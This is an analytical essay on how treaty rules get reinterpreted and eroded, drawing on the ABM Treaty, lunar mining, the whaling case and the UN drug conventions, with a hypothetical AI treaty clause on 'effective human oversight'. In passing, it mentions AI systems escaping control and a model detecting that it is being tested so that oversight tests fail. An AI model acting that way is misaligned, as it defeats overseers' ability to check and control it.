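Each state usually interprets its own treaty duties. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, either in advance or for that dispute. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general. Many treaties set up a committee of experts to comment on how parties behave, but its opinions are not binding unless the treaty makes them so. The International Law Commission has concluded that a party's silence about an expert committee's interpretation should not be presumed to mean acceptance.

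If a decision by a conference of the parties expresses real agreement about what a provision means, it counts toward the treaty's interpretation under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whatever its form. Where the parties don't agree, a state's reading of its own duties is only one state's view. Others can protest, retaliate or, after a serious breach, suspend the treaty, but they can't force the state to change its reading.

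Some parties may also prefer to change the rule openly among themselves, which lawyers call an inter se modification. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty simply does not forbid it, the change must also leave the other parties' rights and duties intact and not undermine the treaty's overall purpose. The states making the change must normally notify the rest. Reformers have proposed this route for countries that want to trade legal cannabis. Two parties to an AI treaty could use it to accept a stricter limit between themselves. They could hardly use it to let each other exceed a cap on training compute, because a dangerous system that escaped or was stolen would threaten the other parties too.

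### How a rule weakens

National laws can make a treaty rule lose its force without any state openly breaking it. If the rule's wording is vague, a government with something to gain can pass a law that adopts the most convenient reading. Other parties may protest, but many keep quiet because the activity is still hypothetical, because protesting against a powerful state is risky, or because they would like the same freedom later. Some copy the law so that their own companies can compete. Once enough states have copied it, lawyers can cite these laws as evidence of what the parties think the treaty means, and a government that still holds to the old reading looks eccentric.

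Political scientists call the weakening of a norm "norm erosion", but a dispute about a norm does not always cause it. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of dispute. In a dispute over application, everyone accepts the norm but argues about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, some states deny that the norm should bind anyone. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect disputes over application to leave a norm intact or even strengthen it, because the parties learn what it requires. They expect persistent disputes over validity to weaken it.

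Their example of the harmless kind is the responsibility to protect, a principle UN members endorsed in 2005, which holds that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. When Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign help after a cyclone in 2008, France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to invoke the principle. Other governments declined, and the argument made it clearer that the principle generally does not cover natural disasters.

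Deitelhoff and Zimmermann judge a norm's health by whether states still describe violations as violations and whether most states comply. They expect fewer disputes over application when rules are precise rather than abstract, and when rules require states to refrain from something rather than to act. A ban on an AI capability would be a duty to refrain, which helps, but states might be able to agree only on very abstract wording. A later book, *International Norm Disputes* (2023), compares six norms and confirms the main finding, provided that disputes over application do not become permanent.

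The theory is weaker at explaining the changes that national laws produce. A government that wants to escape a duty has good reason to present its objection as a dispute over how the rule applies, since that does it less harm than admitting that it no longer accepts the rule.

### Missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to keep only about 100 interceptors each, at fixed sites on land. The idea was that neither side would keep building more nuclear missiles if the other had no shield against them. Article V forbade both to "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

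In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a programme to find a defence against nuclear missiles, possibly using lasers in space. On 6 October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the testing and development of systems using new physical concepts and banned only their deployment.

The argument rested on two pieces of wording. The treaty defined an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, took this to mean that Article V covered only the technology of 1972. A side agreement, Agreed Statement D, dealt separately with systems based on "other physical principles" that might be created in the future, and creating a system involves testing it. Defenders of the traditional reading replied that "currently" only introduced examples,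 and that Statement D concerned fixed land-based systems, the only kind Article V allowed the parties to develop.

The day after the broadcast Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, sent McFarlane a memorandum, Nitze, in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, calling the legal point ambiguous. According to him, Soviet negotiators had resisted American attempts to control future technology and agreed only to limit its deployment. But he saw a cost in the new reading. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and that accusation depended on reading another of the agreed statements in the light of the whole treaty. If American lawyers began to read single sentences in isolation, Soviet lawyers could do the same. (Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.)

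In a directive of 11 October, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), Reagan called the new, broader reading of the treaty "fully justified" but kept the SDI programme within the stricter one. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, denounced the broader reading in Pravda as a "deliberate deceit".

The more effective resistance came from the US Senate, which had approved the treaty in 1972. *The Treaty Power*, by Joseph Biden and John Ritch, gives a partisan account of it, since both men fought the new reading, Biden (later president) as a senator and Ritch as a committee official. Sofaer at first maintained that the Senate's 1972 hearings supported the new reading, then withdrew that part of his analysis and blamed young lawyers on his staff. He argued instead that a president could disregard much of what an earlier administration had told the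 Senate to win its consent.

Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the record of the 1972 debate and reported in March 1987 that no statement in it explicitly supported the new reading. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*, he pointed out that the government had the honest alternatives of seeking to amend the treaty or withdrawing from it. Senator Pete Wilson, who had read the secret negotiating record, thought the American negotiators had failed to win Soviet agreement to the strict reading and then told the Senate that they had succeeded. If Wilson was right, the Senate had approved a different agreement from the one the two governments had made.

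The parties' conduct favoured the strict reading, whatever the negotiators meant, because both had kept to it for 15 years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* noted. Congress blocked money for tests that only the broad reading would allow. In 1988 the Senate approved another arms treaty on the condition that the United States interpret it as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time of approval.

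The dispute affected the programme in practice. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* records the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, complaining at the White House that engineers had designed one test as an interception and that it was now "redesigned to miss". In July 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the strict reading of the ABM Treaty, according to Malamud (1993) in *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*.

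The reinterpretation failed partly because the only other party that mattered objected at once, and partly because the Senate had kept a record and could withhold funding. Most AI treaties would have more parties, and few legislatures have that much control over how their government reads a treaty; in practice, China's does not.

In December 2001 the United States finally took one of Nunn's alternatives, when President George W. Bush's administration gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty. The notice, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, states that the country must "develop, test, and deploy" missile defences, using the same three verbs as Article V. Russia objected but could not prevent the withdrawal. *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Bush, 2002) argued that the two countries had designed the treaty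 for a cold war world that no longer existed. By then the dispute was about the treaty's validity, so a strict reading of its text could not resolve it.

### Mining the Moon

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon, by any means. The treaty does not mention mining. During the negotiations, a French delegate asked whether the freedom to "use" space included exploitation, such as extracting minerals. The Soviet delegate answered that it would be unwise to make rules for situations nobody could yet judge. A Belgian delegate noted that several delegations understood the ban to cover private property as well as sovereignty, and that apparently nobody had contradicted them.

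The United States has argued since at least 1979 that the ban on appropriation protects resources only while they are "in place", so a company may own lunar ice once it has dug it up. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. But fish stocks can recover, and ice in a lunar crater will not on any useful timescale, so a company that emptied the crater would have appropriated most of what made it valuable.

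In 2015 Congress gave American citizens the right to own, use and sell resources they extract in space, while disclaiming any sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017 and offered subsidies to mining companies that moved there. The United Arab Emirates followed in 2019 and Japan in 2021. In 2020 NASA signed contracts with four companies to buy small amounts of lunar soil that they would collect. The government wanted the purchases partly as legal evidence of state practice under the Outer Space Treaty.

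That year the United States also launched the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. Signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory in October 2026, according to NASA (2026). A month earlier, NASA (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of the Outer Space Treaty's signatories supported the Accords.

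The remaining third includes Russia and China. Dmitry Rogozin, who then ran Russia's space agency, said in 2020 that any attempt to privatise the Moon would be illegal. Indonesia told the UN's space committee in 2021 that resources in space should benefit all countries. In strict law, then, the parties have not reached the agreement that Article 31 requires, and the national laws are only supplementary evidence. The signatures are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a government that wants a place in NASA's lunar programme has to accept the whole text, and the phrase "does not inherently" leaves open the possibility that some kinds of mining would be appropriation.

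Scholars still disagree about the law on space mining. Badreddine (2025), in *A Historical Perspective on Space Resource Exploitation*, concludes that neither the wording of Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty nor the drafters' intentions support it, and treats arguments from later practice separately. Someone can therefore accept this conclusion about what the treaty meant in 1967 and still think its meaning has changed since. Osada (2022) thinks that asking whether mining is legal or illegal is too crude, and would ask whether its consequences are reasonable.

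Still, the American reading has become much more widely accepted in a decade. No court has automatic jurisdiction over the question, and a company with a licence from the United States or Luxembourg can plan on owning what it digs up. Some governments have also changed their other commitments. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords in 2022 and then left the 1979 Moon Agreement, which treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind.

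Under Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory, this would be a dispute over application, since nobody defends a right to annex the Moon. The ban on territorial claims looks as strong as ever. But if Article II was also meant to stop the richest countries from taking the best resources first, it has lost much of that function while all the governments involved said they respected it. A limit on AI could weaken in the same way, still banning some remote extreme but allowing everything short of it.

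The space laws spread under favourable conditions. Mining was years away, so the laws had not yet harmed any industry or public in other states, and they came with an invitation to join something attractive. A permissive AI law would probably provoke protests sooner, because companies would start using any new freedom at once, but other governments would also have a stronger commercial reason to copy it.

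### Whaling for science

Whaling governments signed a convention in 1946 to manage the hunt, and in 1982 the commission that runs it voted to suspend commercial whaling. But Article VIII of the convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Japan dropped its formal objection to the suspension under threat of American sanctions, began issuing research permits for the Antarctic in 1987, and sold the meat. Its second Antarctic programme, which began in 2005, aimed to kill 50 fin whales, 50 humpbacks and about 850 minke whales a year.

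Australia sued in 2010. Both countries had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, which is why this case ended in a judgment and the other two did not. Japan argued that Article VIII let the government issuing the permit decide whether a programme was for scientific research. In March 2014 the Court rejected that view by 12 votes to 4. It held that the answer cannot depend only on what that government believes, and asked instead whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

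The judges accepted that the programme involved activities that could broadly be called scientific research, but they found that the killing was not for the purposes of that research. Japan had given little thought to methods that would spare the whales and had not properly justified the number it meant to kill. It then caught far fewer than planned, and no humpbacks, without revising its aims. It could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, and these relied on nine whales.

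Australia and New Zealand had also relied on resolutions in which the whaling commission urged members to use non-lethal methods. The Court refused to treat these as a later agreement or practice under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, because the commission had adopted many of them without Japan's support. So a majority could not tighten the whaling convention over Japan's objection by voting on what it meant. Under the same principle, the signatories of the Artemis Accords could not impose their reading of Article II of the Outer Space Treaty on Russia.

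Japan stopped the programme. In October 2015 it withdrew its consent to ICJ jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea, and that winter its ships returned to the Antarctic under a new research plan to kill 333 minke whales a year. In 2018 it asked the commission to allow some commercial whaling again and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the convention in June 2019 and resumed commercial hunting, but only in its own waters, which ended the Antarctic whaling that Australia had opposed.

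A few months before the judgment, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann wrote about the disputes over whaling. They regarded the one over research permits as a dispute about how to apply the ban, in which Japan took great trouble to show that it was obeying the rules. The dispute over whether the ban should exist was more dangerous. Governments had defended the ban in the 1980s as a temporary measure while scientists worked out how many whales were left, but opponents of whaling kept it in place even after scientists judged some populations safe. Norway resumed commercial hunting in 1993 under its formal objection. Iceland left the convention in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with an objection to the ban, much as Bolivia later did over coca. Several Caribbean and African governments, with little interest in whaling themselves, came to see the ban as rich countries deciding what others may eat.

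Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blamed the shift to disputes over the whaling ban's validity partly on aggressive campaigns against the whaling countries and partly on the lack of any body able to settle disputes about the rules. The International Court of Justice was able to settle the dispute over research permits, and Japan obeyed its ruling. But the Court had no power to decide whether the ban was still fair, and Japan left the whaling convention over that question. *International Norm Disputes* likewise attributes the shift to validity disputes in its modern cases to doubts about whether international institutions were procedurally fair.

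### Three versions of "effective human oversight"

Suppose that 40 states, most with some AI industry, ratify a treaty with this clause: "Each party shall prohibit the development and use of AI systems beyond effective human oversight." The treaty does not define "effective human oversight," and there is no court to interpret it. Three parties write the clause into their national laws.

| State | Systems the law bans | Who checks, and when |
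|---|---|---|
| A | Those that fail tests of whether people can monitor and stop them | A government institute, during development |
| B | Those without a named officer who has the authority and means to switch them off | The company, by signing a declaration before release |
| C | Civilian systems that have refused an order to shut down | A court, afterwards |

State A very probably complies, because it bans what the clause requires it to ban and tries in good faith to find it. Its tests may still give wrong results, especially if a model can detect that it is being tested.

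State C almost certainly does not comply. The clause covers development, but C's law has no effect until a finished system has resisted someone. The clause also has no military exception. Because it requires parties to prohibit development, the gap in C's law is itself a breach from the day the treaty binds C, even if nobody there ever builds a dangerous system. If the clause had only barred states from developing such systems, C could have passed the same law and broken the treaty only when its army built one.

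State B is the difficult case. On the ordinary meaning of "effective", oversight has to work, but an officer with a switch may not understand what the system is doing or may switch off one copy while others keep running. B can reply that the drafters could have asked for monitoring and did not, and that a person able to stop a machine does oversee it. A court following an approach like the ICJ's in the whaling case would ask whether B's rule is a reasonable way to keep systems under control. A judge might ask whether any officer had ever stopped a system, and whether companies tested the switches before they signed. B's law might then pass for a medical chatbot and fail for an agent that can copy itself, though without a court B would decide this itself.

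B's law is also the most likely to spread, since it costs little and looks respectable, whereas C's would embarrass any government that copied it. After ten years, 25 parties might have laws like B's, while A and two others have objected in writing and the remaining 12 have taken no position. B could not then claim that the parties agree on its reading, because three have rejected it. If those three had also kept quiet, B could argue that the other parties should have reacted to so many laws and that their silence meant acceptance.

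The objections would not stop companies in the 25 countries from building what B's law allows. A's companies would ask why only they must pass the institute's tests, and the easiest response for A's government would be to adopt B's law too. It would not have to leave the treaty or admit a breach, because it could announce that it had reconsidered what "effective" means.

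## How do the drug control treaties decide what is banned, and have they worked?

In the example of the 40 states, nobody had the job of updating the treaty's wording or checking how each party applied it. The UN drug treaties, which more than 180 states have joined, assign both jobs. A committee of experts assesses each substance, a commission of governments votes on restricting it, and an independent board monitors what the parties do. This system has largely stopped legally made narcotics from being diverted to the illegal market as they cross borders. Illegal production and drug use have still grown, though it is hard to say how much of that growth better treaties could have prevented.

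### Medical and scientific purposes

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 replaced several earlier agreements. Under Article 4, parties must limit the production, trade, use and possession of listed drugs "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes". The convention does not define these purposes, so Britain and the United States both comply even though British doctors can prescribe heroin for severe pain and American doctors cannot.

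The convention has four lists, called schedules, and scheduling a drug means placing it on one of them.

| Schedule | Examples | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| I | Opium, morphine, cocaine, coca leaf, cannabis | The full set |
| II | Codeine | Slightly lighter rules for pharmacies |
| III | Tablets with a small dose of codeine | Few |
| IV | Heroin (also in Schedule I) | The full set, and a ban if a party thinks it appropriate |

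Governments also have to keep the legal supply close to what patients need. Each year they tell the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a group of 13 specialists who serve in a personal capacity, how much of each drug they expect to use. The INCB sets an estimate for any government that does not send one. Leaving stocks aside, if a country estimates that it needs 100 kg of morphine, makes 60 kg and imports 40 kg, other parties must refuse to export more to it that year unless its government files a higher estimate. Exporters also need a certificate from the importing government for each shipment. Governments later report what they made, traded and used, so the INCB can compare one country's exports with another's imports.

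Within each country, manufacturers and traders need licences. Farmers who grow opium legally must deliver the whole crop to a state agency. The legal scholar Neil Boister explains in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* that the convention's drafters kept the League of Nations' principle of "indirect control", under which international bodies supervise governments and only governments regulate companies and people.

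Delegates from 73 states negotiated the convention in early 1961, and many wanted strict rules mainly for drugs that other countries produced. Growers of opium, coca and cannabis wanted loose rules for crops and tight ones for synthetic drugs. Industrial countries such as Britain, Switzerland and West Germany opposed restrictions on what their factories made. The United States, France and Sweden, among others, wanted strict limits. To reach agreement, the delegates dropped proposals for an outright ban on the most dangerous drugs, a closed list of seven opium exporters and a mandatory embargo on states that broke the rules. The United States had first proposed a single convention but thought the result too weak. According to Boister, it cast the only vote against a 1962 UN resolution in favour of the new treaty.

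The manufacturers did better in the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which covers drugs such as LSD, amphetamines and barbiturates. It also has four schedules and a licensing system, but it does not require governments to send estimates. The third treaty, the 1988 convention against illicit traffic, requires parties to criminalize trafficking and help each other prosecute it. It also covers chemicals used to make drugs.

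### What each government may judge for itself

The drafters left several duties to national judgement. A party must ban a Schedule IV drug only "if in its opinion the prevailing conditions in its country" make a ban the best way to protect public health. The duty to ban growing opium poppies, coca or cannabis plants depends on a similar judgement. The 1961 duty to punish drug offences is subject to each party's "constitutional limitations".

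The best-known clause of this kind is Article 3(2) of the 1988 convention. It requires parties to make possession for personal use a crime, but only "subject to its constitutional principles and the basic concepts of its legal system". In 1994, Colombia's constitutional court struck down penalties for possessing a small personal dose. Such a ruling is hard to call a breach, because the clause allows for constitutional limits. Jelsma and Armenta (2015) add in *The UN Drug Control Conventions* that none of the three treaties requires a state to make drug use itself a crime.

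These exceptions concern punishment. They do not clearly allow a government to license shops that sell a drug for pleasure, because the rule limiting drugs to medical and scientific purposes has no exception for constitutional principles. This is one reason legalizing cannabis has caused much more argument than leaving possession unpunished.

### How a drug gets onto a list

A government or the WHO can start a review of a drug. The WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence assesses the drug's effects, risks and medical value, and the WHO then makes a recommendation to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND). The CND has 53 member states, which the UN's Economic and Social Council elects. Under the 1961 treaty, the CND decides by a simple majority of the members voting, while under the 1971 treaty at least 36 members have to agree. Any party can appeal to the Council within 90 days of a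 decision under the 1961 treaty.

A new listing binds all the parties, including those that voted against it or had no vote, and no parliament has to ratify it. This is an unusually large power for a UN body. The 1971 treaty limits it slightly by letting a party, in exceptional circumstances, declare that it will apply only a minimum set of controls to a newly listed drug.

The CND usually agrees with the WHO about new synthetic drugs. In March 2026 it listed two nitazenes, opioids more potent than fentanyl, and the synthetic cannabinoid MDMB-FUBINACA. A United Nations transcript records votes of 48, 49 and 49 in favour, with none against and one abstention, by Qatar.

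Governments have been less willing to follow the WHO's advice on drugs they regard as symbols. In 2002 the WHO's experts advised moving dronabinol, a medical form of the main intoxicating ingredient of cannabis, to the least strict schedule of the 1971 treaty. Some governments did not want to appear to relax the rules on cannabis, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND) did not act. In 2007 the WHO recommended a stricter schedule instead, and the CND postponed its decision. Jelsma and Armenta report that the Netherlands pushed for a vote on a third recommendation in 2014, and the CND rejected it. In 2020 the CND voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis itself from Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty, but left it in Schedule I.

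### What a state risks

If the INCB suspects a serious breach, it can ask the government to explain. It can then propose corrective measures and report the matter to the other parties, the CND and the Council. As a last step, it can recommend that parties stop selling drugs to the country, stop buying from it, or both. It cannot force governments to do any of this, and it cannot send inspectors without the government's consent. Boister notes that drafters proposed local inquiries and a mandatory embargo, but delegates rejected both to protect their states' sovereignty.

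The INCB has apparently never recommended an embargo. An embargo would be an awkward penalty because it would stop only the legal trade, and patients would be the first to suffer. A party can also take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, but none has done so.

The strongest pressure on countries has come from outside the treaties. A 1986 US law lets the president cut aid to countries that fail to act against drugs. In September 2025, Trump put Colombia in that category for the first time since the 1990s, but he waived the cut.

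### Bolivia asks about the coca leaf

People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves or brewed them as tea for thousands of years. The leaves typically contain 0.2% to 0.8% cocaine, and *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026) compares their effect to that of coffee. A WHO committee concluded in the 1950s that chewing coca was a form of addiction. The 1961 convention then put the leaf in Schedule I alongside cocaine and gave parties 25 years to abolish coca chewing. In 1995 a WHO research project found no harm to health from traditional use, but the WHO never published the findings, according to Jelsma, because the United States threatened to cut its funding.

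Bolivia, which has an exemption for coca leaf chewing on its own territory, asked the WHO in June 2023 to review the leaf's status. Colombia backed the request a year later. The WHO hired four teams of academics, who spent more than a year reviewing the scientific literature. Their report, published in September 2025 and listed in French as *Feuille de coca*, describes low toxicity, little evidence of dependence, and no clinically meaningful harm to public health from using the leaf.

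Fourteen experts met in Geneva from 20 to 22 October 2025 to decide what to recommend about coca leaf. Under the treaty, they could recommend keeping it on the list if it was liable to abuse and ill effects like those of drugs already listed, or if it was "convertible" into one of them. FDA's *International Drug Scheduling* (2026), a notice from the American medicines regulator, includes the UN's account of their reasoning.

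The evidence of abuse and ill effects was weak. In a study of more than 1,300 people who had chewed coca, 2.3% met the criteria for dependence. Nobody had documented a fatal overdose from traditional use. The committee accepted that chewing or drinking coca did not seem to pose a particularly serious risk, although it wanted better data on long-term safety.

The committee relied on convertibility instead. Under WHO guidance, a substance is convertible if a clandestine manufacturer could easily and profitably turn it into a controlled drug. Making cocaine from the leaf needs no special skill or equipment. The committee estimated that a hectare of coca bushes produces about 4.2 tons of fresh leaves a year, which yield roughly 5 kg of cocaine powder. It also cited a 34% increase in world cocaine production in 2023, and thought that relaxing controls on the leaf "could pose an especially serious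 risk to public health". It added that some national laws already exempt traditional use.

In December 2025 the WHO recommended no change. The CND held no vote when it met in March, because a recommendation to keep a drug where it is leaves nothing to decide. WHO (2026) later wrote that the CND had "confirmed" the committee's conclusion, but the governments that wanted a change never had a chance to vote for it. Under the 1961 treaty, the CND can reject the WHO's advice to move a drug but cannot move one without such advice, so the committee's fourteen experts were able to end the matter.

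#### Did the WHO misread the treaty?

*Coca Chronicles*, by Martin Jelsma and John Walsh, argues that the WHO stretched the word "convertible". Jelsma works for the Transnational Institute, a research group that campaigns for drug law reform, and Walsh for a Washington human rights group. They say the term refers to precursors, chemicals whose molecules a manufacturer can turn into a drug. Thebaine, a substance in some poppies, is on the list because chemists can convert it to morphine. Cocaine is already in the coca leaf, and a solvent merely separates it out, as the WHO's own reviewers had said. When the committee reviewed other plants, such as khat and kratom, it had never treated ease of extraction as convertibility.

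The critics have the better argument about the word, and the text of the convention gives them some support. It defines the manufacture of drugs to include "refining as well as the transformation of drugs into other drugs", which treats refining and transformation as different things. According to Jelsma and Walsh, the WHO replied by citing its guidance and the "spirit" of the convention. A WHO committee had made a similar argument in 1992, when it kept the leaf on the list because cocaine is easy to extract from it.

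They also dispute that removing coca leaf from the schedules would weaken controls on cocaine. Separate articles of the 1961 convention regulate coca growing, the 1988 convention makes it a crime to grow coca for illegal cocaine, and these rules would remain in force. Jelsma and Walsh calculate that a trafficker would need about 700,000 Colombian coca tea bags, costing almost $90,000, to extract one kilogram of cocaine, which sells wholesale in Europe for about $20,000.

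That calculation settles the worry about tea bags, but it does much less to settle the worry about leaf in bulk. A sack of leaves costs far less per gram than retail tea, and a larger legal crop would give traffickers more places to buy from. Licences might prevent that, as the critics expect. But the Andean countries have not managed to keep their existing crops away from traffickers, so the committee's caution is easier to defend than its reading of the treaty.

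Jelsma and Walsh also object to how the WHO chose its experts. They say it deliberately left out anyone from the Andes or with previous expertise on coca, for fear that they might have fixed opinions. Observers from the INCB and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) advised the committee on treaty law. The United States, France and Peru had all publicly opposed removing the leaf, and Jelsma and Walsh suspect that the committee wanted to avoid a political fight. They cannot prove this, and a committee worried about cocaine could have reached the same result without any pressure.

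The argument matters beyond coca because the WHO in effect gave a treaty term a wider meaning than the WHO had previously applied, without needing any government's vote. Reformers now put some hope in a panel of 19 independent experts that the CND set up in 2025 to recommend improvements to the whole system. By March 2026 governments had pledged about $486,000 for the panel, a little over half of the amount needed to fund it fully.

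### Leaks from the legal trade

In the 1920s much of the illegal supply came from legal factories. League of Nations officials estimated that companies had shipped about 100 tons of opiates to unknown destinations in the second half of the decade. A 1931 treaty introduced the estimates that the 1961 convention still uses. Today the INCB finds hardly any diversion of narcotics from international trade.

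This is the treaties' clearest success. The improvement followed the new controls, and certificates and matching records are a plausible cause. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that no drug treaty covers, provides a rough comparison. Chloé Carpentier, who led work on the World Drug Report 2026, said at its launch that some of the ketamine sold illegally in Western and Central Europe comes from the medical supply chain, where traffickers divert it during importation. Some cities there have opened clinics for people whose urinary tracts it has damaged, she said, according to a United Nations transcript.

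The system is much weaker against leaks inside a country. From the late 1990s, American companies promoted opioid painkillers so aggressively, and doctors prescribed so many, that legal pills helped start an epidemic of addiction. The estimates did not prevent this, because the American government decides how much opioid medicine Americans need.

### New drugs that are not on the lists

Traffickers can get around a ban on named molecules by changing the molecule. Authorities found 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, up from 582 the year before, according to UNODC's *Identified NPS*. UNODC (2026) reports that authorities had not seen 118 of these before. Governments have identified about 1,500 such substances since 2005, more than four times the number under international control.

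The WHO reviews substances one at a time, and listing can take years. American police first seized MDMB-FUBINACA in 2017, nine years before the CND listed it. American laboratories first detected a nitazene from the same round in 2023, about three years before its listing. China told the CND that it had already restricted nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids as whole classes. A class rule covers molecules that nobody has made yet, including some that might have become useful medicines.

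The treaties are partly responsible for this variety, because a new molecule is valuable to a trafficker mainly while it is legal. National lists create the same incentive, so the problem would exist without the treaties. The harm is also smaller than the number of substances suggests. Carpentier said that fewer people use the new substances than use any controlled drug, so the total harm is still contained, although nitazenes have already killed hundreds of people in Western and Central Europe. Early data suggest that the number of new substances on the market did not rise again in 2025.

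### A larger illegal market

An estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024, according to the World Drug Report (UN News, 2026). That was 6.2% of people aged 15 to 64, up from 5.2% a decade earlier. About 256 million used cannabis, which some countries have legalised, 63 million used opioids, 32 million used amphetamines and 25 million used cocaine. The total number of users has grown by 34% since 2014, partly because of population growth and partly because of better data. The proportion of people using drugs rose by only 20% (UNODC, *List of findings*).

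Cocaine has grown fastest. Illegal production reached 3,708 tons in 2023, according to ReliefWeb. Carpentier said it had multiplied by nearly five in ten years, which she attributed to larger plantings and better yields.

*Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), by IDPC, a network of groups that campaign against punitive drug policy, concludes from such figures that punitive control has "utterly failed" to achieve its own aims. The figures show that the treaties have not achieved what their drafters wanted, but not how many people would have used drugs without them. Almost every state has joined, so there are no countries outside the system to compare.

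The treaty rules on cocaine have also barely changed since 1988, so they are unlikely to explain a sudden increase in the last ten years. Events in Colombia, the largest producer, are more likely causes. The government stopped spraying coca fields from the air in 2015, and after the 2016 peace agreement other armed groups took over areas that the FARC guerrillas had controlled. The long-standing ban may still have helped create the market, since it keeps prices high enough for people to risk prison.

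Supporters of the treaties cite the fall in opium production, but national governments caused much of it. The world produced about 41,000 tons of opium in 1906–07, and UNODC estimates that 2,100 tons were produced illegally in 2025. China grew most of the earlier crop, and its government ended production there through its own campaigns, mainly after 1949. More recently, the Taliban banned opium growing in Afghanistan in 2022, and production there dropped by 95% the following year. Stocks will probably run out around the end of 2026, and UNODC fears that synthetic opioids will replace them.

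### Arrests

UNODC estimates that police or courts dealt with about 5.9 million people for drug crimes in 2024, roughly two-thirds of them for using or possessing drugs, and that courts convicted about 2.2 million of all those accused. The 1988 convention gave governments a reason to pass laws against using or possessing drugs, but Article 3(2) also let them avoid doing so. IDPC counts 39 countries where at least one jurisdiction has decriminalised some drug offences. The treaties are therefore more responsible for arrests of traffickers, which they plainly require, than for arrests of users.

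### Who gets morphine

The 1961 convention recognises that patients need narcotics for pain and obliges parties to make enough available, but in much of the world they have not. A commission of the medical journal The Lancet calculated in 2017 that countries had distributed 298.5 tons of medical opioids a year, measured as morphine, from 2010 to 2013, and that low-income countries received 0.1 ton. The commission estimated that covering the worldwide shortfall would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest retail prices that some rich countries pay.

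According to Carpentier, the main barriers are cost and supply, too little training for medical staff, and a fear of addiction that the North American opioid crisis has made worse. Rich countries apply the same treaties and have plenty of morphine, so the treaties cannot be the whole explanation. But licences, special storage and record-keeping cost a rural clinic proportionately more than a large hospital, and many governments have added rules and penalties beyond what the treaties require. A government can raise its estimate at any time, but if its health ministry bases each estimate on the previous year's low sales, it will keep requesting almost no morphine.

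## How did cannabis and coca become legal in countries bound by the drug treaties?

Cannabis is still in Schedule I of the 1961 convention, so every party must limit it to medical and scientific purposes. Canada and the United States are both parties, yet adults in Canada and much of the United States can buy it for recreational use in licensed shops. Neither government got the treaty changed first. American officials argued that it already gave them enough flexibility, while Canadian ministers admitted that they would be breaking it. The other parties had no practical way to stop them. Bolivia instead left the convention and rejoined on terms that let its people keep chewing coca leaf.

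By December 2025, Canada, Uruguay and 28 jurisdictions in the United States had laws allowing people to produce and sell cannabis for non-medical use, according to the World Drug Report 2026 (UNODC's *Cannabis legalization and regulations*). Two of the American jurisdictions, Virginia and Washington, D.C., had legalised possession but not commercial sale (LIMSWiki, *Legality of cannabis*). More than 380 million people now live where adults may legally use cannabis, up from 20 million in 2015 (IDPC, *The UNGASS decade in review*, 2026).

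All these governments have to explain how their laws fit with Article 4(c) of the 1961 convention. The article obliges parties, "subject to the provisions of this Convention", to limit the making, import, export, "distribution of, trade in, use and possession of drugs" to medicine and science.

### Keeping the ban but not enforcing it

The Netherlands began to relax its policy in 1976, when parliament separated cannabis from drugs it considered more dangerous. Prosecutors later agreed not to prosecute "coffeeshops" that sold small amounts to adults and followed certain rules. Selling cannabis is still a crime, but the Netherlands argues that the treaties only require a state to make trafficking punishable and let prosecutors decide which cases are worth bringing. The 1988 convention calls on parties to use that discretion to make drug enforcement as effective as possible, so the Netherlands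 joined it with a reservation protecting its policy.

This argument answers the duty to punish better than it answers Article 4, because a government that knowingly lets shops sell cannabis every day is hardly limiting the trade to medicine. The policy also left the coffeeshops without any legal supplier. According to *Cannabis* (2026), a report from the EU's drugs agency, EUDA, the government began an experiment in 2025 in which licensed growers supply the shops in ten municipalities. A licence is hard to describe as a decision not to prosecute. The Transnational Institute (TNI) reports that the government had told parliament its own legal advisers thought the plan "presumably in breach of current international and European law".

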